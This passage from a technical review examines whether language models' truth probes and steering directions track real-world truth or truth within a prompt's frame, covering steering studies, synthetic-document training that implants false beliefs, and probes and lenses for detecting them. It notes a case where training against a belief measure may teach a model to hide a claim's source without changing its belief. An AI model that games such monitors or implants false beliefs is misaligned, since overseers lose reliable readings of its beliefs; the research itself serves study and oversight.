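Schouten and colleagues changed the activations for a premise and measured the effect on the probe's score for a later statement. In Llama-2-13B, they shifted the activations at the word "correct" after each premise, and at the full stop following it, towards "false" in layers 8 to 14. The shift equalled the distance between the average activations for true and false statements. The probe's scores fell for later statements that the premises support and rose for those they contradict. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points.

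The push was not applied to the tokens of the later statement, so its effect must have come through the model's attention. Attention did not simply copy the push forward, because that would have moved supported and contradicted answers the same way. The model seems to use a premise's position along this direction to infer what follows from it. The effect is fairly small, however. By comparison, relabelling the premises "incorrect" in the prompt lowered the scores of supported answers by 9 to 28 points in the same model, depending on the probe.

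Of the five experiments, this one is closest to how a story works, since a reader also judges later sentences by what earlier ones established. But the premises were true in the real world and the prompt affirmed them, so a push towards "false" contradicted both. Schouten and colleagues also measured the result along the same direction they had pushed along, so their experiment shows that one score influences another, but not that the model's answers changed.

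### Steering after misleading sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues found that two false sentences about the languages people speak made Llama-3-8B much less likely to complete a third sentence correctly. They then added three times the difference between the average true and false activations at layer 11, at every position in the prompt. This generally made the correct word more probable, even after false sentences.

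Here the context made a false answer more likely, and the push moved the answer back towards the real world. This is modest evidence that the direction represents real-world truth. However, the false sentences were unrelated to one another, so they implied no particular wrong answer to the last sentence that a direction for frame truth could have favoured. The push may also have made the model rely more on its memory in general, as the team's theory of how truth directions form would predict. A prompt with a consistent false worldview would be a better test, because a push towards frame truth should then make the real-world answer less likely.

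### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues asked whether the directions that work for many kinds of statement are also the ones that affect answers. They added a fixed vector at layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, again at every position, and tested the model on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log-probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

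Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, a factor of about 0.93, because it made the wrong answer more probable by a larger factor than the correct one. A direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which the questions did not involve.

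These effects are small, and they were largest where the model already strongly preferred the correct answer and minimal where it preferred the wrong one, so the pushes mostly changed its confidence and did not correct its mistakes. The prompt contained no story, so the experiment cannot separate real-world truth from frame truth. But it weakens the inference from a probe's output to the model's behaviour, which a safety team might want to make. Even if a broadly trained probe still marks the Ptolemaic astronomer's claims as false, the model's behaviour may depend on other directions.

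### The same push in different conversations

Lampinen and colleagues intervened at a different token, the one just before the model answers a yes-or-no question. They trained a new direction there to predict whether the answer is "yes". With no earlier conversation, pushing along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to all questions, including those whose correct answer is "no". After the conversation about chakras, the same push made it more likely to answer "no". After the conversation about consciousness, the effect was much the same as with no conversation.

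Gemma may still have estimated the real answer and then reversed it to suit the role, so that a push towards "this is really so" produced a "no". Gemma's own answers fit this to some extent, since they had reversed completely on chakras but only partly on consciousness. Alternatively, the conversation may have changed what the direction represents, which is closer to Lampinen and colleagues' interpretation. Two conversations are too few to decide between these explanations. Lampinen and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't test the causal role of their main probes, which read the token after the answer has begun.

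### Which results bear on real-world truth and frame truth

| Study | Position of the push | What the researchers measured | Did the context conflict with the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | End of the statement | The answer TRUE or FALSE | No |
| Schouten and colleagues | End of the premise | Probe score of a later statement | No |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Every position | Probability of the correct word | Yes, with unrelated falsehoods |
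| Ying and colleagues | Every position | Preference for the correct answer | No |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Just before the answer | Tendency to say "yes" | Yes, with a sustained role |

Only two of the five studies set real-world truth against truth within the prompt's frame, so only those two can help show which kind determines the model's answers. The first study's results slightly favor real-world truth, and the second's are consistent with either. None of the five studies used an explicit story.

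The differences between the experiments also make their results hard to combine. A push at the end of a statement can change how the model judges that statement, while a push just before the answer may only make a particular word more likely. A push three times the gap between the average false and average true statements moves the average false statement well past the true one, into a region the model may rarely encounter. It can also disturb unrelated features. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) explains that models often store several features along overlapping directions, so adding one inevitably changes others. If the text becomes less fluent or the model less certain, its answer may change for reasons unrelated to truth. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar effect when they steered models towards saying "I don't know". On questions where the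 models' wrong answers were unstable, even random pushes with a side effect matched to that of the steering raised the rate of that reply by 1 to 9 percentage points.

### A switch between settings

A model might also keep the two kinds of truth apart with a switch that determines which setting an answer comes from. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested this in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. Their prompts gave one object two colours, such as a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting, and then mentioned the object again. Other prompts replaced the painting with a film, a dream, someone's belief or a hypothetical. The models were small, with about 3 billion parameters.

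Simple hand-built interventions failed, so Steele and colleagues trained a set of at most four directions to act as the switch between settings. They copied the part of the activation along those directions from one run into another, training the directions so that the copy would change which colour the model gave. This controlled the answer, and directions trained on one kind of setting also controlled answers in the others, far better than random directions did. The researchers conclude that the model stores the colours separately from a marker for which setting to read.

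However, the prompt states both colours, even the one "in reality", so the model can give either one without using its knowledge of the world. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) tests prompts that conflict with that knowledge, such as one that gives London as the capital of France. It identifies a single direction that determines whether a model answers from the prompt or from what it learned in training. The direction worked across several datasets in Llama 3.1, but it may not be general. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) reports that steering along it had minimal effect on a different task, in which models relied too much on the prior probability of each answer.

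Such a switch could explain the result with misleading sentences. The intervention in that experiment may have made the model rely on its memory instead of the prompt, without changing how true it represented any statement to be.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies steers separately along a direction for real-world truth and one for frame truth. To find the two directions, a researcher would need statements on which they vary independently. The astronomer prompt supplies all four combinations:

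| | True for the astronomer | False for the astronomer |
|---|---|---|
| True in the real world | The Moon travels around the Earth | The Earth travels around the Sun |
| False in the real world | The Sun travels around the Earth | The Earth is flat |

Write μ_TF for the average activation of statements that are true in the world and false in the frame, and likewise for the other groups. The two directions are then

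θ(world) = ½[(μ_TT − μ_FT) + (μ_TF − μ_FF)]

θ(frame) = ½[(μ_TT − μ_TF) + (μ_FT − μ_FF)]

The researcher would train these directions on many frames and test them on new ones. The researcher would then shift the model's activations along these directions at the end of one statement, such as "The Earth travels around the Sun", and ask the model about the statement twice. The inside question comes from a pupil of the astronomer, and the outside question asks the ordinary assistant about the actual solar system. The table shows how the probability of accepting the statement should change.

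| What the model relies on | Frame push towards true: inside, outside | World push towards false: inside, outside |
|---|---|---|
| Separate signals for frame and world | up, no change | no change, down |
| One signal for both | up, up | down, down |
| A real-world signal, reversed for the role | no change, no change | up, down |

If the intervention switches the model between settings, a push towards the real world should make the astronomer accept that the Earth travels around the Sun and deny that the Sun travels around the Earth, without changing his view of the Moon. A push towards "true" should instead make him more likely to accept whichever statement it is applied to.

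Jayabahu recommends varying which symbol stands for which answer, which would also keep an intervention from working merely by making the word "yes" more likely. The story would also need some questions where the character lies, to separate what is true in the story from the prescribed answer. Each intervention should disturb the model on unrelated text by the same amount as a set of random interventions. The researcher should also check fluency inside the story, because Sadeghi and Becker warn that equal disturbance on neutral text does not guarantee equal disturbance elsewhere.

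If a push along the direction changed nothing, that result would mean little unless the same push had already worked in an easier case. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a steering method changed none of 400 answers in a check set in advance, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion from it. Plain statements with no story could provide that check for the real-world direction, and a story about an invented town could provide it for the frame direction, because the story's facts have no real-world counterpart.

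## Comparing prompted falsehoods with falsehoods a model was trained to accept

If a truth probe gives the astronomer's claims high scores, researchers can compare those scores with the same probe's scores for a false claim that a model accepts as true of the real world. They can come close to producing such a case by training a model on documents that treat a false claim as ordinary knowledge. A prompted falsehood should score like the trained one if the model accepts it as true of the real world, and differently if the model treats it as fiction.

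### Training on synthetic documents

The usual method is synthetic-document training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Believe It or Not* to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, they began with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. A language model expanded this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Llama to predict all the text.

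A model learns real facts in much the same way, and unlike character training, these documents don't ask it to play a part. Training on them still doesn't guarantee that the model believes them. If a model is a predictor of documents, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, it might learn only that a certain kind of document gives 450°F as the oven temperature for cakes.

The 24 facts vary in plausibility. Some contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Others are technical falsehoods, false versions of recent events, or claims about events after Llama's original training data ended. For comparison, Slocum and colleagues gave the original Llama the same facts in a system prompt. They had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the most effective one.

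### Behaviour under questioning

Some of the tests required the model to use the fact without being asked about it. For the cake fact, these included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The prompted and trained models both usually answered as if the planted fact were true, though less often when it was blatantly false. Acting on a claim therefore doesn't show that a model has accepted it.

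The prompted and trained models diverged when Slocum and colleagues challenged them. One instruction began "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked for an answer based on common sense and first principles. It greatly reduced the prompted model's agreement with the planted facts but had only a slight effect on the trained models. The trained models also mostly stuck to the planted facts through four turns of debate with another model.

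In one example, the prompted model answered that a 2022 Kansas amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution had passed by 52% to 48%. When the user said that answer came from a model with false beliefs, it correctly replied that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. It could still produce the real result, as one would expect if it had treated the prompt as a story or an instruction.

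But a model might also abandon a claim when challenged because it believed it only weakly. Someone who reads a single news report and then hears that it was wrong will drop the claim, without ever having thought the report was fiction. Robustness to challenge measures how firmly a model holds a claim, which is not quite the same as whether it takes the claim to be about the real world. The trained models were also sometimes inconsistent. The one trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

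### Truth probes on both kinds of falsehood

Slocum and colleagues then trained a truth probe on the altered model's activations after layer 35, using 200 true and false answers about which category something belongs to. They applied it to two-choice questions with one real and one planted answer. They counted a question in favour of the planted fact only if the probe classified the planted answer as true and the real answer as false.

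By this measure, prompting and training both succeeded for most falsehoods, but not for the most implausible ones. The probe therefore gave similar results for a model that readily abandons a falsehood and one that defends it.

The most likely explanation is that the probe tracks the answer the model is supposed to give. When a system prompt states 450°F, that becomes the expected answer, and the probe learned from a task in which "true" meant "the right choice". Von Klinski and colleagues' compliance test showed how easily probes fail to distinguish the two. Slocum and colleagues also tried ordinary chat replies, where the probe favoured the planted facts less strongly. But it often favoured them in the original model too, so those results are hard to interpret.

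The probe became more informative when Slocum and colleagues added the instruction about false training. Its scores moved back towards the real facts, and did so more for the prompted model than for the trained one. A tester could therefore compare the scores before and after a challenge. But the challenge also changes the answer the model is supposed to give, so even a large drop doesn't prove that the model had been treating the claim as a story.

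In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues checked whether any linear probe could tell trained falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They included implanted true facts so that the probes could not succeed merely by detecting synthetic documents. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, using real-world labels, and tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data and three of the five about earlier events.

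To see what this kind of probe relied on, the researchers broke its direction down into features that respond to recognisable kinds of text. One of the 20 most important features responded to hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if someone hit a baseball thrown at 90% of the speed of light. This hints that the model represents some implanted falsehoods a little like hypotheticals. Other important features responded to what is normal or conventional, and the synthetic documents contain many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have partly detected the documents' style. Slocum and colleagues also caution that a probe's ability to distinguish a claim from the truth does not mean the model disbelieves it.

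### A frozen probe on four trained worlds

A probe trained on the altered model can adapt to whatever the training changed. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, avoided this by fitting a truth direction once on the original Qwen3-32B and keeping it fixed. They fitted it on statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, along with their negations, using the layer 49 activations at the last token of each statement.

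They then trained three copies of the model on each of four sets of documents about why people use AI chatbots, with different random starting values for each copy. The sets describe the same tasks and settings, but each gives users a different main motive: helping others, advancing their own legitimate goals, getting a task done, or exploiting other people.

On the frozen direction, the world each model was trained on scored as more true than the other three. When Kumar and colleagues negated the claims, the score for that world fell and the scores for the others rose in all 12 models. The world a model was trained on also scored as more true on nine further facts about each world.

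This is better evidence than the two-choice test, because the statements stood alone and no prompt called for a particular answer. Likelihood could still explain the result, since training on more than 12,000 documents that share a claim makes the claim more probable as text and its negation less probable. Scoring the same statements in the original model, after a prompt that presents one of the worlds as real, would show how much of the effect depends on training.

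The models' behaviour is some evidence that they had learned more than a phrase. In a trust game, a model could send up to $10 to another player, who might return some of it. After seeing a record of exploitative play, models trained on the exploitative world sent an average of $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. They also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. This resembles what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by use, because the claim affects decisions well outside the documents.

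The frozen direction still worked on ordinary facts after training, with a median AUROC of 0.96. However, when the threshold was set so that 1% of false statements passed as true, the probe recognised only 50% of the true ones. Letting 5% pass raised this to 76%.

### Words that surface while a model reads

Sutradhar and Roger used a different method, the Jacobian lens from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens takes an activation from a middle layer and lists the words it would make the model more likely to write, now or later. It estimates this effect by averaging over many prompts, so the list reflects what the activation usually leads to and not only its effect in the current prompt.

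Sutradhar and Roger placed a fact in a marked part of Qwen3-8B's system prompt. They took readings just after it, averaging over layers 16 to 28, and counted how many of the top ten words meant "false", "wrong" or something similar, in English or Chinese.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average number of "false" words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | true | 0.007 |
| Original | false | 0.534 |
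| Trained on documents about that false fact | false | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about a different false fact | false | 0.324 |

The lens therefore separated a prompted falsehood from a trained one, which Slocum and colleagues' standard probe had not done. The last row is a control showing that synthetic-document training did not simply stop such words from surfacing. The original model's count was also high during an answer that asserted the false fact, so the lens and probe results do not differ merely because one method reads the fact and the other reads the answer. The lens may detect whether the model is disposed to call a claim false, while the probe may detect whether an answer fits the prompt. The studies also used different models and facts.

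Training could change the activations in ways that make the lens less accurate, so Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model. The results were the same. However, they fitted their lenses on only 24 short texts, whereas Gurnee and colleagues had used a thousand prompts.

A high count suggests that the model rejects a claim, but a low count doesn't show that it accepts the claim as true in the real world. The English word list includes "mistaken" and "bogus" but not "fictional", "story" or "pretend", so a model that read the prompt as fiction might have a low count. Gurnee and colleagues report that "fictional" appears when a trained assistant plays another character. Counting words for fiction separately would directly test whether the model was treating a passage as a story.

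Sutradhar and Roger also caution against training on a measure of belief. They rewarded a model for answering as though the planted fact were true and not mentioning the part of the prompt it came from. This may have taught the model to stop mentioning the source without changing how much it believed the fact, which made its good results on similar tests harder to trust. The same risk would apply to a truth probe if developers trained a model to produce the scores they wanted.

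### Can the trained model still tell fact from fiction?

A trained model is a poor reference for "taken as actual" if the training has also made it accept other inventions. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this reality drift. They test for it by asking questions such as "Is the Tyrell Corporation real or fictional?" and starting the model's reply with "It is". The belief score compares the probabilities of the two possible endings. In the version that Sutradhar and Roger used, it is

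p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

Here e is the entity (a person, place or thing). The separation is the average score for real entities minus the average for fictional ones. It is 1 if the model distinguishes them perfectly and 0 if it does not distinguish them at all.

Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on documents about the habits of an invented AI system. The model then scored unrelated fictional things as real much more than before. Its score rose from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, and from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter. These scores somewhat exaggerate the problem with famous fiction, because when the model wrote its own replies, it called such things real less often.

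Sutradhar and Roger found a smaller drift in Qwen3-8B, mostly for names that someone had just invented, such as the Ondari River:

| Model | Score for real entities | Score for invented entities | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to accept any fact in the marked part of the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

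For famous fictional entities, the separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925 after training on a single false fact.

The drift also affected truth probes, which Nutter and colleagues applied to statements that an entity exists. In Qwen3-14B, the gap in probe scores between real and invented entities fell from 30.0 to 9.7 percentage points. Most of the change came from lower scores for real entities, whereas in the direct questions it came from higher scores for invented ones. With probes fitted on the original model, the AUROC for separating real entities from famous fiction dropped from 0.84 to 0.65. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC barely changed.

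A high score for a trained falsehood may therefore partly reflect a weaker general distinction between real and invented things. Nutter and colleagues reduced the drift considerably by putting a tag before each document, as Slocum and colleagues had also done. A model they trained on the documents before its assistant training showed almost no drift. Such a model would make a better reference, though it costs far more to produce. With any trained reference, a tester should also score statements containing unrelated fictional and invented names.

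### A worked reading with invented numbers

The evidence suggests a procedure for testing whether a model treats a scenario as real or as a story. Suppose a prompt describes how Canada moved its capital from Ottawa to Toronto in 2019. All the scores and error rates in this example are invented.

The tester first scores plain true and false statements without a scenario. The average scores set Sturgeon and colleagues' calibrated scale, on which 0 is an average false statement and 1 is an average true one. The tester then adds the scenario and scores the planted claim, the real fact it replaces, a consequence the prompt does not state, and facts the scenario does not change.

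Each statement appears once inside the frame, as a reply to a colleague at the scenario's foreign ministry, and once outside it, as a reply to someone checking a school atlas who asks a new question about the actual world. The outside question should not reveal whether the scenario was true, because a model that had accepted the scenario might reasonably reject it if the question described it as fiction.

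The table shows three possible results, with the inside score first in each pair.

| Statement | Suggests "actual" | Suggests "story" | Suggests probe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto is the capital of Canada | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Canada's parliament meets in Toronto | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| Canada borders the United States | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.4 |
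| Canada borders Brazil | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| Paris is in France | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.6 |
| Paris is in Spain | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If the probe tracks frame truth, the "actual" and "story" models have identical inside scores, so a test that stays within the scenario cannot separate them. A probe that tracks default belief would give the "story" model 0.1 for Toronto and 0.9 for Ottawa both inside and outside. In either case, the outside score is the one that matters for telling the two models apart.

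The statement about parliament helps to detect whether the probe is only responding to repetition. If "Toronto is the capital" scored 0.9 but the statement about parliament, which follows from it, stayed at 0.1, the probe might be responding to a sentence that had just appeared in the prompt. In the last column, the probe scores facts about borders and Paris nearly the same as falsehoods, or lower, so its high score for Toronto has no clear meaning. The tester should then check whether a probe refitted under the scenario also fails, because the frozen probe may be at fault.

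A model that has not left its role could also produce the "actual" pattern. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversation about chakras, the probe reversed on the topic under discussion but still worked on general facts. If something similar happened here, Toronto could score 0.9 even outside the frame, while the rows about Paris would look normal. The tester should therefore also check what the model does in an unrelated task, such as addressing a letter to the Canadian parliament. A model trained on the same false fact would provide a further comparison, especially if the tester repeated all the readings after a challenge.

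Even occasional failures of this kind can make the verdict unreliable. Suppose the model takes 100 of 1,000 scenarios as actual and 900 as stories. The probe gives the "actual" pattern for 90 of the 100, but it also inverts on 10% of the stories and gives the same pattern for another 90. Half of the "actual" verdicts are then wrong. In general, the share that are right is

0.9a / (0.9a + i(1 − a))

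where a is the share of scenarios that the model takes as actual and i is the inversion rate on stories.

| Inversion rate on stories | Model accepts 50% of scenarios | Accepts 10% | Accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% right | 91% right | 48% right |
| 5% | 95% right | 67% right | 15% right |
| 10% | 90% right | 50% right | 8% right |

The right-hand column may be the most realistic for planted falsehoods that contradict what a model already knows. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, the original Qwen3-8B still asserted such a falsehood after two rebuttals in only 0.6% of conversations, though it may have briefly accepted others.

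Scoring more statements from the same scenario helps only if their errors are independent. With a 10% error rate per statement, a majority vote over five independent statements would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the inversion affects a whole topic, as in the chakras conversation, all five statements will be scored wrong together and the vote's error rate will stay at 10%.

To estimate the inversion rate, the tester needs many different scenarios that the model clearly treats as stories. If none of 300 such scenarios produced an inversion, the tester could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1% for similar scenarios. That bound would not extend to scenarios designed to pass for reality, because they differ from openly fictional ones in exactly the respect the test is meant to measure.
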